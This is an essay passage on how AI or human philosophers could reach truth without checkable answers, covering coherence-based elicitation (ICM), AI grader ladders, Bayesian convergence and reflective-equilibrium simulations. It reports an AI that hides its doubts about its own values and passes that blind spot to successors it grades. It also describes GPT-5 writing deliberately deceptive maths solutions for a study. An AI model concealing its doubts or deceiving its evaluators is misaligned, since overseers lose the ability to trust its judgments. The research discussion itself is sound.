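In 1688 William Molyneux asked John Locke whether a person born blind, who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch, would recognise them by sight on first being able to see. In 2011 researchers reported testing this on children in India soon after surgeons had treated their blindness. The children could not at first match what they saw to what they had felt, though they soon improved. It took less time to settle whether Gottlob Frege's theory of sets was consistent. The theory implied that every condition picks out a set, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to Frege with a proof that this leads to a contradiction.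 Logical induction covers questions like this one, which a proof can settle, at least once someone has stated them in a formal language.

Such answers usually remove one option and leave several. Russell's proof showed that Frege's theory was inconsistent, but it didn't determine which theory should replace it. Suppose three theories start with weights of 50, 40 and 10 percent and a proof eliminates the first. The other two rise to 80 and 20 percent, but the odds between them stay at 4 to 1.

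It is also hard to know in advance which questions will stay unanswered. In 1835 Auguste Comte declared that people would never know what the stars are made of. About 25 years later, chemists and physicists were using the sun's light to work out its composition. Even the dispute over presentism may be open to evidence, because many philosophers think that special relativity, which has no universal present moment, counts against presentism. A learner in a partial monitoring game at least has the feedback table and can work out whether its game is hopeless. Philosophers have no such table, nor an agreed table of losses, so they often can't tell a hopeless question from one that is merely hard.

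Another objection is that the theorems describe worst cases. In the quiz, a learner that always answers "true" does perfectly if all the claims happen to be true. Similarly, a philosopher whose weights never move may have started with good ones, and nobody has shown that ethics or time is a worst case for human intuition. This objection is correct, so the results don't show that philosophers are wrong about anything. But if philosophers are right, it is because of their starting weights, which no outcomes will ever correct, and no theorem about M shows how to choose those weights.

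Mixed cases are probably the most common. Philosophers use much the same methods on some questions that get answers and many that don't. One could weight the methods by their record on the answered questions, but the regret bound would apply only to those questions. Two methods could have given identical probabilities on every question that ever got an answer and still disagree about all the others. The odds between the methods would then never change, just like the odds between presentism and eternalism.

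## Can other signals replace the missing answers?

A philosopher who never sees the right answers can still score theories by a stand-in signal, such as how well the theories fit people's intuitions or how coherent their claims are. The regret bounds for M and for Schurz's predictor still hold with such a signal, but they cover only how well a reasoner predicts the signal, as with forecasts of a panel's votes.

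Suppose every question has a right answer, yes or no, and the signal is wrong on a share e of the questions. A method's error rate as measured by the signal then differs from its true error rate by at most e, so the method that looks best can be worse than the truly best one by at most 2e. That limit is 10 percentage points if the signal is wrong on 5 percent of the questions, and 100 points, which any method meets, if it is wrong on half of them. Nobody can measure e without the right answers, so we need some other reason to think it is small.

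### Intuitions as data

The 2018 post *My take on agent foundations* compares philosophy to science with sparse and noisy data. The data are intuitions about what concepts should mean, and the hypotheses are definitions or principles that try to capture them. Philosophy progresses when a simple new theory fits the data much better. One example is the theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, which shows that anyone whose preferences meet a few requirements of rationality acts as if maximising expected utility. Utilitarianism and deontology, which judges acts by duties, also fit many moral intuitions, but the author considers both far from satisfactory.

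Description length gives "fits much better" an exact meaning. Suppose someone has recorded 1,000 intuitions about cases. Theory A matches 900 of them, and a predictor that gives A's verdict a probability of 0.9 each time has a total loss of about 469 bits. Theory B matches 950, and a predictor that gives B's verdict a probability of 0.95 has a total loss of about 286 bits. M will then give more weight to B's predictor unless its program is at least 183 bits longer than that of A's predictor. With the same rates of fit but only ten intuitions, B's advantage would be less than 2 bits, and the starting weights would largely determine which predictor had more weight.

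Random noise in the intuitions is a fairly small problem. If 30 percent of intuitions are wrong at random, a theory with a true error rate of 10 percent will disagree with 34 percent of them, and a theory with a true error rate of 20 percent will disagree with 38 percent. The better theory still has the lower disagreement rate, although detecting the difference takes roughly six times as many cases as it would without the noise.

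Systematic error is much worse. Suppose two moral theories disagree about duties to distant strangers, and people's intuitions side with the less demanding theory in 80 percent of these cases. That theory may be right and the intuitions 80 percent reliable, or the demanding theory may be right and the intuitions wrong 80 percent of the time, because people care too little about those they can't see. Each intuition is equally likely under either hypothesis, so, as with presentism and eternalism, no amount of data would change the odds between them. A reasoner could have almost no regret in predicting intuitions and still not know which theory is right.

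People also disagree about what the data are. The author admits there is much less consensus on this than in science, but attributes the disagreement to confusion rather than to philosophy being inherently subjective. On this view, part of a philosopher's skill is knowing which intuitions to discard as noise. That may be true, but the philosopher needs a rule for discarding intuitions that doesn't depend on the theory being tested. Otherwise, they could make any theory fit perfectly by discarding every intuition that conflicts with it. A commenter made the related objection that philosophy is circular because no set of foundations has everyone's agreement, so one can always challenge a theory by challenging its assumptions.

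The philosopher Timothy Williamson also regards philosophy as a science. According to *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, a forum post from April 2026, he holds that philosophy, like mathematics, is not a natural science, but that it differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from one another. He thinks it advances through the small contributions of thousands of researchers, some great and some mediocre.

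Williamson disagrees with the 2018 author about what philosophers study. He thinks epistemologists mainly study knowledge, not the concept of knowledge, just as ornithologists study birds, not the concept of a bird. If he is right, a theory could perfectly capture people's intuitions about the concept of knowledge and still be wrong about knowledge. One commenter doubted the comparison because parthood, for example, is far less obviously distinct from our concept of it than birds are from our concept of them. Another argued that physicists and mathematicians can take their categories for granted once they have defined them, but philosophers also have to study how people form categories.

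Williamson recommends precision, formal models that make testable predictions, and respect for the constraints that other disciplines impose, according to *Must Do “Must Do Better” Better* (2025), the abstract of a talk that criticises his methodology. Those constraints can bring in real outcomes, as when physics bears on theories of time. But when a formal model of knowledge predicts whether the person in a Gettier case knows something, philosophers test that prediction by judging the case, so the data are again people's judgments.

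### Success on questions that can be checked

If philosophers and scientists use much the same methods, a method's record in science is evidence of how well it will do in philosophy. The researcher Carl Shulman has a plan for getting AI to do philosophy that relies on this idea. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a July 2026 guest post for the research organisation Forethought, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog calls it arguably the most promising such plan.

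The first step in the plan is to train several superintelligent AIs, each with a different "epistemic constitution", or set of rules for forming beliefs. The constitutions might differ in how much weight they give to intuitions, how they rank simplicity against fit with the data, or whether they give judgments about particular cases priority over general principles. People then test which AIs do best on questions with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics, physical science and forecasting. Finally, they ask the AIs that did best the philosophical questions and trust their answers.

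The selection step has a guarantee because the correct answers become known. With 20 constitutions and 10,000 questions, Schurz's weighted average would score within about 0.031 of the best constitution. Trusting the winner in philosophy requires the further assumption that the best method for checkable questions is also the best, or nearly the best, for those that can't be checked.

This assumption can be weaker than it sounds. If moving from checkable questions to philosophy raises every method's average loss by the same amount, give or take δ, then the method that did best on the checkable questions will be within 2δ of the best method in philosophy. For example, suppose two methods have average losses of 0.10 and 0.12 on checkable questions, and philosophy adds 0.20 to each, give or take 0.05. At worst, the first method ends up at 0.35 and the second at 0.27, so choosing the first gives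 a loss 0.08 higher. The plan can work even if philosophy is harder for every method, and fails only if it is much harder for some methods than for others.

One could estimate δ between checkable fields, for instance by choosing a method on its record in mathematics and then testing it on forecasting. If Williamson is right, δ for philosophy should be about as small as it is between two sciences. The April 2026 post draws a similar conclusion, that anyone who can build AIs to automate the natural and formal sciences can also build AIs to automate philosophy. But its author thinks Wei Dai is more likely to be correct. The post quotes Dai as saying that people understand how science works much better than how philosophy does, and that the methods look different, at least superficially. He would therefore find it suspicious if the same AI-based methods happened to work equally well for both.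 A commenter asked why philosophy has nothing like Solomonoff induction or set theory if it is just another science.

Even a small δ wouldn't help if the contest ended in a tie, as it might between two constitutions that differ only in whether they rely on moral principles or on moral intuitions about cases. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that good reasoning may not lead to the right moral view without the right starting intuitions, but replies that superintelligent AIs would probably lack some common human biases, such as the failure to grasp how much larger one problem is than another. Removing those biases would correct errors people already recognise, but it wouldn't settle which of two unbiased-looking starting points is right.

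Bentham's Bulldog also suggests mixing the views of the best AIs. Mixing has a small guarantee that doesn't require any answers. Suppose three tied AIs give a claim probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, which average 0.6. If the claim is true, the squared error of the average is 0.16, while the three AIs' squared errors average 0.22. If the claim is false, the figures are 0.36 and 0.42. Either way, the mixture's squared error is 0.06 lower than that of an AI picked at random, on average. The mixture may still do much worse than the best of the three, which nobody can identify.

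### Judges who recognise better work than they can produce

Many people can tell that the moral philosopher Derek Parfit did very good philosophy, though few could match it. The "escalating ladder" proposed by Bentham's Bulldog relies on this ability to recognise better work than one can produce. Human philosophers would grade AIs on philosophical competence, and developers would use the grades to train AIs that are somewhat better than the graders. Those AIs would then grade the next generation, and so on. The graders would assess the quality of the reasoning and try to ignore whether they agree with the conclusions, unless a conclusion is so absurd that something must have gone wrong.

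Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind outlined a research programme in 2018 that anticipated this idea. According to the Alignment Newsletter's summary, a system that learns from human evaluations can surpass humans at tasks that are easier to evaluate than to demonstrate. When a task is also too hard for humans to evaluate, simpler systems trained in the same way can help them evaluate it.

A guarantee for the ladder would have to build on the reliability of each round. If each round has at most a 1 percent chance of selecting worse reasoners, the chance of this happening at least once in 20 rounds is at most 20 percent. Each generation would also have to recognise work sufficiently better than it can produce. Suppose the best human philosophers score 100 on some scale of competence and can reliably judge work up to 110. If every generation can judge work 10 points above its own level, ten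 rounds reach 200. If the margin halves each round, to 5, 2.5 and so on, the ladder never gets past 120, even though every generation can still recognise better work than it can produce. A gradual narrowing of the gap could therefore stop progress, even if Bentham's Bulldog is right that it would be surprising for the gap to disappear abruptly.

The ladder could also succeed by its own standard and still not reach the truth. Bentham's Bulldog considers the possibility that an ideal follower of Kant reasons as well as an ideal utilitarian, in which case more competence could lead to different conclusions. The blogger replies that people already know many things they couldn't have learned from good form alone, such as that the universe didn't begin five minutes ago with every appearance of age, and that no leprechaun appeared in the bedroom, made soup and vanished.

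These examples show that knowledge doesn't always need a revealed outcome, but in each of them nearly everyone starts with the same overwhelming odds. M would probably also assign a low probability to the five-minute universe, because a program that specifies all the false traces of a past is likely to be longer than one that computes the past. Kantians and utilitarians have no such shared starting point, and a grader who ignores conclusions can't give them one.

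Training could also distort the graders. *A Conflict Between AI Alignment and Philosophical Competence* considers an AI that developers have trained to be highly confident that it should share or serve human values. Such an AI might suppress any philosophical argument that casts doubt on this, profess uncertainty about ethics in general without applying it to its own values, or hide its doubts. On a ladder, an AI with this blind spot would give low grades to successors that reasoned well about the subject, and each generation would pass the blind spot on. Philosophers at the bottom could look for it in the first AIs they grade, but the later judges would be AIs that shared it.

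Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is about a 60 percent chance that humanity could, even in principle, create AIs able to answer the big moral questions correctly, and doesn't claim that any of these plans is certain to work.

### Coherence

Another possibility is to score answers by how well they fit together, so that no judge is needed. Researchers have tested this on language models, which learn to predict text and can use the same ability to predict answers. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced a method called Internal Coherence Maximization, or ICM. It takes a large set of claims without labels and searches for the set of true-or-false labels with the highest score

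U = α · P − I.

Here P measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, as a sum of log probabilities. I counts logical inconsistencies, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem both labelled true, and α sets the balance between P and I.

Consistency alone can't distinguish a correct set of labels from its opposite. One illustration has four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on a software test is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. To be consistent, the labels must mark one claim in each pair as true. The labels false, true, false, true do this, but so do true, false, true, false. ICM selects the first set only because the model has learned a concept of harmlessness from its training text, which makes those labels more predictable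 to it.

The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. At each step the program picks a claim, gives it the label that the model considers most likely given the others, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and occasionally keeps one that lowers the score, so that it doesn't get stuck. Wen and colleagues then trained models on the resulting labels and compared them with models trained on labels from outside:

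| Task | Accuracy with ICM's labels | Accuracy with outside labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school maths problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| Which of two replies is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% |

The outside labels were the correct answers for the first three tasks and individual people's opinions for the last, where the test standard was a majority vote of four people. Human annotators got only about 60 percent right on the blog posts. The results looked so good that Wen and colleagues suspected the correct labels had leaked, so they deleted those labels from their files and reran the method. One of them also replicated the findings with separate code and a different model. In another test, they put labelled examples in the models'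 prompts, using either ICM's labels or equally accurate labels with randomly placed errors. The models did worse with the randomly placed errors, so the coherence of the labels mattered as well as their accuracy.

They also used ICM to train a version of the assistant Claude 4 Sonnet. On average it matched a version trained on high-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and coding.

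Wen and colleagues designed one task to make ICM fail. They imagined someone who prefers poems that mention the sun, and asked the model only which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's idea of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun. The method can only bring out concepts that a model already has. If the right ethical theory depends on a distinction that nobody has written about, searching for coherent answers is unlikely to find it.

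#### What theory guarantees for coherence

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) explains these results with ideas close to Solomonoff's. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability the model gives the whole set. The most coherent set is therefore the one the model can describe in the fewest bits, and the model's probabilities serve the same purpose as M's starting weights.

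In their example, people choose sauces for burgers and fries. The most coherent pair of answers is mayonnaise on both, which has probability 0.3, while mustard on burgers with ketchup on fries has probability 0.175. But for burgers alone, mustard has probability 0.35 and mayonnaise 0.3, and for fries alone, ketchup has probability 0.35 and mayonnaise 0.3. Someone who guesses mustard and ketchup will therefore get 0.7 answers right on average, while someone who guesses mayonnaise twice will get 0.6. So even when the model's probabilities are exactly right, the most coherent set of answers may not have the most correct answers.

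Qiu and colleagues prove a lower limit on accuracy, but it requires some correct answers. Draw N questions at random and reveal their answers. Then choose the set of answers with the best trade-off between accuracy on those N questions and description length. If the model needs C bits to describe the fully correct set, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

accuracy ≥ 1 − √((4C + 2 log₂ e + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N).

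With C = 100 and δ = 0.01, the limit is about 80 percent for 10,000 revealed answers, about 35 percent for 1,000, and zero or negative for 416 or fewer. For coherence with no revealed answers, they offer only a conjecture with a heuristic argument. Even this relies on a model that has already learned from correct examples, which they describe as supervision from pretraining.

The theorem also assumes that the revealed answers are a random sample. In philosophy, they would be answers to the questions somebody managed to settle, which are unlikely to be typical. So relying on coherence with a few known answers requires much the same assumption as Shulman's plan.

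Their experiments also suggest that too much coherence can reduce accuracy. When they ran the method on a small language model with sets of 100 maths questions, average accuracy rose from 24.9 to 35.6 percent over 40 rounds. But runs peaked at an average of 45.9 percent, typically around the twentieth round. Some of the gap between peak and final accuracy is luck, since the peak is the best of 40 rounds, but Qiu and colleagues also saw runs collapse into narrow sets of answers that were highly coherent and often wrong. They recommend stopping early. With maths questions, one can tell when to stop by checking the answers, but philosophers couldn't tell when accuracy had started to fall.

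In another experiment, GPT-5 wrote both honest solutions to hard maths problems and deliberately wrong but convincing ones. When a very small, much weaker model judged the solutions directly, it gave higher probabilities to the deceptive ones. But the honest ones scored better on a measure of how well solutions to related problems predicted each other. This is good evidence that coherence can expose errors a judge would miss, at least where truths support one another and falsehoods tend to conflict. It is less clear that false philosophical systems conflict with themselves, since Smith's utilitarian and contractualist had each removed every conflict from their views.

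#### Questions without checkable answers

*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) applies ICM to opinions. For each persona, the method looks for the set of labels that is most coherent from that persona's point of view. A model then uses examples with these labels to predict the persona's other answers. On survey questions from around the world, accuracy was 71.7 percent with ICM's labels and 71.2 percent with the persona's actual answers. On a second opinion survey, the accuracies were 81.9 and 81.0 percent.

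This is a success for anyone who wants an AI to represent many points of view. But it also gives reason to doubt that coherence leads to the truth, because the method worked for personas who disagree with each other. Coherence can complete a utilitarian's views about as well as a Kantian's. Without a persona, the model's own probabilities determine which views it favors, and those may reflect how often people have defended each view in writing.

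*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tests such methods under less favourable conditions. Its datasets contain prominent features that have nothing to do with truth, uneven numbers of true and false claims, or questions that the model can't answer. All the methods did worse when a prominent feature competed with truth, and combining several predictors helped only partly. The methods were also often overconfident on normative questions, which are about what is good or what one ought to do. The paper warns that such failures could go unnoticed without correct labels to compare against.

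### Feedback that is uncertain at every level

Each of these proposals treats something as fixed, whether the data, the first judges or a model's probabilities. In *Learning Normativity* (2020), the AI researcher Abram Demski proposed a research agenda for systems that learn norms without treating any feedback as final. His main example is language. Children learn to use words correctly even though the speakers they learn from make mistakes and the corrections they receive may be wrong. The kind of system Demski wants could be uncertain about a piece of feedback, its own interpretation of that feedback, or the standard behind that interpretation, and people could correct it at each level.

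This seems to lead to an infinite regress, since each correction may need correcting. A small calculation, which isn't Demski's, shows that a regress can still give a definite answer. Suppose a claim starts at 50 percent, and a teacher says it is true. The teacher is either competent, and right 80 percent of the time, or no better than a coin flip. If the probability that the teacher is competent is p, the probability of the claim becomes 0.5 + 0.3p. The probability that the teacher is competent also starts at 50 percent, but a second teacher vouches for the first, a third for the second, and so on.

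With five teachers, the claim ends up at 71.5 percent if the fifth is certainly competent and at 71.3 percent if the fifth is certainly useless. Each level reduces the effect of the level above it to 30 percent, so the assumption about the top level hardly changes the result.

The result depends heavily on what one assumes about teachers in general. If competent teachers are right 95 percent of the time, the claim's probability approaches 91 percent instead of 71. If the teachers all come from one tradition and share its mistakes, they will vouch for each other just as readily, and the calculation will look the same. Demski's agenda sets out what such a system should be able to do but doesn't prove that it would reach the truth. The system would at least let people act on the discovery that a standard was wrong, which a reasoner with fixed weights can't do.

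| Signal | Guarantee | Assumption needed to reach the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Intuitions | Predictions of the intuitions nearly as good as any rival's | Errors in intuitions are rare or random, and people can agree on which intuitions count |
| Success on checkable questions | A score close to the best method's on those questions | Philosophy is about equally harder for every method, and the methods don't tie |
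| A mixture of several systems | A squared error no larger than the systems' average, whatever the right answer is | The systems are good on average |
| Judges of better work | A limit on the chance of a bad selection, if each round is reliable | Judges can recognise better reasoning by a lasting margin, share no blind spot, and don't face equally good rivals with different conclusions |
| Coherence | A lower limit on accuracy, given enough revealed answers, and no proven limit without them | The model can describe the correct answers briefly, and the revealed answers are a random sample |
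| Feedback uncertain at every level | None proved | Teachers are usually better than chance and don't share the same errors |

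## Do independent reasoners converge, and would their agreement show truth?

Agreement is another possible substitute for the missing answers. If people start from different views, reason separately and reach the same conclusion, the conclusion seems more likely to be true. This helps only if separate reasoners converge and a shared mistake would not have been just as likely to produce their agreement.

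### When Bayesians come to agree

In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the best-known theorem about convergence between reasoners. Suppose Ruth and Sam see the same growing evidence and both update by Bayes's rule. If every event that has positive probability for Ruth also has positive probability for Sam, then Ruth gives probability 1 to their forecasts merging, meaning that the largest difference between their probabilities, across all events, shrinks to 0. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* also covers the two-sided version. If the reverse condition holds too, both of them are certain that their forecasts will merge.

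Mixtures easily meet this condition because a mixture gives an event positive probability whenever any predictor in it does. Two people who each mixed all the computable measures, with any positive weights, would both be certain that they would eventually agree.

Nielsen and Stewart's *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* examines how much the theorem assumes. The shared evidence must eventually settle every event the two people have opinions about. Ruth's certainty comes only from her own probabilities, so it doesn't help if events take a course to which she gave probability 0. The condition on positive probabilities applies to events that depend on infinitely many observations, such as long-run frequencies, as well as to single observations.

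The last requirement is easy to violate. Suppose Ruth is sure that a coin is fair and Sam is sure that it lands heads 60 percent of the time. Both give every finite run of tosses a positive probability, so each can update on anything they see. But Ruth gives probability 0 to the long-run share of heads being 60 percent, Sam gives it probability 1, and no number of tosses will change either opinion.

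Now suppose Ruth is less dogmatic and gives probability 0.7 to the fair coin and 0.3 to the biased one, while Sam is sure that the coin is fair. Nielsen and Stewart prove that Ruth must then give probability 0.7 to merging with Sam and 0.3 to polarising, where polarising means that the largest difference between their probabilities approaches 1. She must therefore give probability 0 to their ending up a moderate distance apart.

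Reasoners can polarise in this sense and still differ only moderately about the next toss. If the coin is biased, Ruth will end up giving the next toss a 60 percent chance of heads and Sam will still give it 50. They disagree totally only about the long run. According to *Compatible Measures and Merging*, forecasts of the near future can converge in many cases where the Blackwell–Dubins condition fails. For example, if a coin has a 30 percent chance of heads, the forecasts from Laplace's rule approach 30 percent, although the rule always gives probability 0 to a long-run frequency of exactly 30 percent.

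Philosophy most clearly fails the requirement that evidence settle everything, as the dispute between presentists and eternalists shows. The condition on positive probabilities is doubtful too. Philosophers often reject a rival view as incoherent, not just improbable, and nobody gives any probability to a theory that nobody has thought of. Nielsen and Stewart also deny that rationality requires the condition, since there is no principled way to decide whose probabilities one's own should match. The philosopher of science John Earman suggested that shared judgments about what has probability 0 may help to define a scientific community. If so, the members agree partly because the definition excludes people who wouldn't.

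Even if two people's opinions merge perfectly, they needn't reach the truth. If both consider only a 25 or 50 percent chance that a coin lands heads, and it actually lands heads 90 percent of the time, both will become confident that it is fair.

### How the same evidence can drive people apart

Over a finite period, shared evidence can increase disagreement even if no one makes a mistake. In one of Nielsen and Stewart's examples, two polling experts forecast an election between parties A and B. One expert gives A a 5/12 chance of winning and the other gives it 7/12. They then learn who won each party's primary. The first expert considers A's nominee its weaker candidate and lowers the estimate to 1/3. The second considers the same person the strongest candidate in the race and raises the estimate to 2/3. In general, evidence moves two people in opposite directions on a claim when one thinks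 the evidence is more likely if the claim is true and the other thinks it is more likely if the claim is false.

Philosophical arguments can easily have this effect, because many of them show that several claims stand or fall together. Suppose Ruth gives each of ten claims a probability of 60 percent, Sam gives each 40 percent, and both treat the claims as independent. An argument then convinces them that the ten are either all true or all false. Ruth's odds that all ten are true become (0.6/0.4)^10, or about 58 to 1, so she now gives every claim about 98 percent, while Sam gives every claim about 2 percent. Making their views more systematic, as philosophers try to do, has turned a mild disagreement into a strong one. The economist Tuval Danenberg shows in *Bayesian Polarization* (2025) that public evidence that issues line up with each other can polarise Bayesians. Some public evidence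 can polarise them persistently on every issue at once, though stronger forms of polarisation remain impossible.

### Simulated philosophers

Few philosophers calculate with Bayes's rule. Reflective equilibrium is closer to what they do, and several researchers have simulated it.

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, represent a topic as a short list of sentences and their negations, linked by valid arguments. A simulated agent has a set of commitments and a theory, and tries to maximise

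Z = α₁ · A + α₂ · S + α₃ · F,

where A measures how well the theory accounts for the commitments, S how much the theory implies from how few principles, and F how faithful the commitments remain to those the agent started with. The weights α₁, α₂ and α₃ add up to 1. The agent picks the best theory for its current commitments, then the best commitments for that theory, and repeats these steps until nothing changes. It always reaches such a point, because the score never falls and there are only finitely many combinations to try.

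So a single reasoner of this kind is certain to settle. Of 500 runs that started from random commitments, 95 percent ended with the highest possible score. In three quarters of those, the theory implied all of the reasoner's commitments and nothing else.

But more than one view can have the highest score. In one example, principle 1 implies sentences 3, 4 and 5 and rules out 6, while principle 2 implies 5, 6 and 7 and rules out 4. An agent that starts out accepting sentences 3 to 7 can adopt either principle, keeping three of its five commitments and getting the same score either way. The simulation breaks the tie at random, so the same agent might reach a different philosophy on a second attempt.

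Freivogel used this model to compare agents with different starting points in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (2023). He generated 13,000 random topics of seven sentences each and gave each topic two random sets of starting commitments. In a full equilibrium, the score is the highest possible and the theory matches the commitments exactly. In 2,444 cases, each starting point led to only one full equilibrium. The two equilibria were identical in 648 of these cases, or about 27 percent.

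Freivogel also measured a weaker kind of agreement, whether two agents' commitments could be combined without contradiction. Across all pairs of equilibria, reflection raised the share of compatible pairs from 7 percent to 31 percent, so it brought the agents closer together, but most pairs still contradicted each other.

In another experiment, he started agents from all 2,186 possible sets of commitments on each of 30 topics. For a typical topic, 870 of these starting points led to a full equilibrium, with only 22 different equilibria among them. Freivogel concludes that reflective equilibrium supports pluralism but not the view that anything goes. His results fit this description for whole systems of belief, but less well for single sentences, because on every topic, each sentence appeared in some equilibrium and its negation in another.

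Much of the convergence seems to come from the preference for systematic theories. With a weight of 0.55 on systematicity, the share of compatible pairs rose from 18 percent at the start to 57 percent at the end. With a weight of 0.10, it rose only from 13 to 23 percent. Such agreement doesn't by itself show that the theories are true, because a shared preference for simple theories will bring people together whether or not the truth is simple.

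Freivogel's agents start with much in common, including the list of sentences, all the valid arguments and the weights. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) varied how much agents have in common. Their ten agents classify 32 cases, each described by five yes-or-no features. A principle consists of a central case and a limit on how far other cases may differ from it. When an intuition about a case conflicts with the principle, the agent can suppress the intuition, change the central case, change the limit or postpone the decision.

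The model guarantees that each agent reaches equilibrium, but when the ten agents started with different principles, they usually reached nearly ten different equilibria. Even agents with the same initial principle tended to diverge, and more so when they had more intuitions, because each conflict gave them another chance to revise their principles differently. They converged well only when they also shared their ways of handling conflicts, their ranking of the features, the number of intuitions and the order in which they considered the cases.

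Baumgaertner and Lassiter think real communities are unlikely to share that much. They suspect that when such communities do agree, interaction between members helps produce the agreement. If so, the agreement is weaker evidence of truth than it looks, because the members did not reach their views independently.

The two models differ too much for a direct comparison of their numbers. Neither includes a correct answer, so neither can test whether the agents who agree are right.

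### What philosophers believe

The 2020 PhilPapers survey invited 7,685 philosophers, most of them in English-speaking countries, to answer up to 100 questions. About 23 percent, or 1,785 people, completed it. The table gives the share who accepted or leaned towards each answer. People could choose more than one answer or reject them all.

| Question | Most popular answer | Next most popular |
|---|---|---|
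| Is there an external world that we can know about? | Yes: 80% | No, reality is mental: 7% |
| Does God exist? | No: 67% | Yes: 19% |
| Are there moral facts? | Yes: 62% | No: 26% |
| Is there free will? | Yes, and it is compatible with determinism: 59% | Yes, but it is incompatible with determinism: 19% |
| Is the mind physical? | Yes: 52% | No: 32% |
| Which theory of ethics is right? | Virtue ethics: 37% | Deontology: 32% |

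Consequentialism, the third main theory of ethics, had 31 percent support. Even after Gettier, about a fifth of those asked accepted the definition of knowledge as justified true belief.

From these figures we can set an upper limit on how reliable philosophers are without knowing which answers are right. If exactly one of the three theories of ethics is right, at least 63 percent of the respondents did not accept it.

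Philosophers' opinions also change slowly. A 2009 survey asked philosophers at 99 leading departments 30 of the same questions, and 931 replied. The organisers compared these results with those from comparable departments in 2020 and calculated each answer's swing, the change in its lead over the average answer to the same question. The largest swing was 7.5 points, away from the view that the standards for knowing something are the same in every conversation. The next largest was 6.7 points towards non-classical logic. Some swings favoured an existing majority, such as 3.5 points towards the compatibility of free will with determinism, but others favoured minorities, so there was no general movement towards consensus.

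Most swings among people who answered both surveys were under 2 points, so some changes in the departments came more from people joining and leaving than from people changing their minds. On whether there is knowledge that doesn't depend on experience, departments moved towards "yes", while the people who answered twice moved slightly towards "no". Such turnover could eventually produce a consensus even if no argument persuaded anyone.

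The philosopher David Chalmers argues that there has been no large collective convergence to the truth on the big questions of philosophy. He can argue this without knowing the truth, because a group that is still divided can't have converged on it. His claim allows that some individuals have found the right answers, and that philosophy makes progress in other ways, such as by finding better arguments and distinctions. Only 4 percent of the respondents in 2020 thought that philosophy makes no progress at all.

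*Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) adds that the long growth in professional philosophers' output hasn't brought convergence on the big questions either. It cites optimists such as Daniel Stoljar, who holds that philosophers have answered many of the big questions of the past and that new ones have replaced them. He may be right about particular questions, but the surveys can't show it because they cover only questions still in dispute.

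### Would longer reflection help?

Continuing disagreement may just mean that people haven't reflected enough. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill consider this possibility for ethics in *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025). They think it's unlikely that most people with power, even given advanced AI and reasonably good conditions, would find the right moral view and want to act on it.

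People already agree about a lot, which is one reason for optimism about convergence. Nearly everyone values health, wealth and freedom, and many moral disputes turn out to be about facts, such as what would happen if euthanasia were legal. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so agreement about them conceals different ultimate aims. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values only the satisfaction of preferences can both support better hospitals, but they might want very different lives if technology allowed them to design ideal ones.

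Social pressure can also produce agreement. In 1890, after long pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Moorhouse and MacAskill raise a similar doubt about the spread of liberal values over the last few centuries. People with modern values will naturally see a trend towards those values as progress, and a different course of history might have produced a different trend.

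They compare present moral opinions to people who have each walked ten metres from the same spot. The walkers are still close together, but that is little evidence of where they will be after a hundred miles. Superintelligent advisers could remove factual and reasoning errors, but the opinions of people with different starting points and ways of reflecting might still diverge.

Their main argument applies whether or not there are moral facts. If there are, the right view may well strike most people as strange and demanding, and people might then avoid learning it, or learn it and not care. If there are none, nothing forces different people to reach the same result by reflecting. Even two utilitarians who care only about pleasure would converge only if they agreed on which experiences count as most pleasant, which physical systems produce them most efficiently, and how to weigh simplicity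 against intuition while reflecting.

Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that people are more likely to agree in their moral beliefs if there are moral facts. In the half of the argument that assumes such facts, they mainly doubt that people would act on those beliefs. That doubt matters for whether the future goes well, but agreement in belief would be enough for the question of whether inquiry finds the truth. People who prefer not to know the moral facts might still prevent agreement, but probably not everyone would prefer that.

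The comparison with walkers also assumes that nothing draws them to the same place. In Freivogel's simulations, reflection made views somewhat more alike on average, because agents who wanted systematic theories had fewer to choose from. But the remaining contradictions would be enough to support Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument, since they think small differences about what is valuable could lead to very different ideal futures.

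In an interview with Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful, expecting that what is objectively good and what humans would want on reflection will ultimately coincide. If so, it would matter less which one people asked an AI to pursue. The interview also covers reasons intelligent AIs won't necessarily converge on good values.

### How much agreement among AI systems would prove

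Another proposal in the same interview is to train AI systems with different epistemic constitutions and see whether they converge. On this proposal, their agreement would itself be a sign that they had found the truth, whereas Shulman's plan uses questions with checkable answers to choose between such systems.

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved that a majority can be much more reliable than its members, which gives some support to treating agreement as evidence of truth. If 101 people each have a 60 percent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. But if each person's chance is only 40 percent, the majority is wrong about 98 percent of the time.

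AI systems may not make independent errors, because developers train many of them on much the same text. A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose each system is right 80 percent of the time, and that "yes" and "no" are equally likely in advance. On some share c of the questions, every system repeats the answer of a common source, which is itself right 80 percent of the time. On the rest, the systems answer independently. If n systems all say "yes", the odds that they are right are

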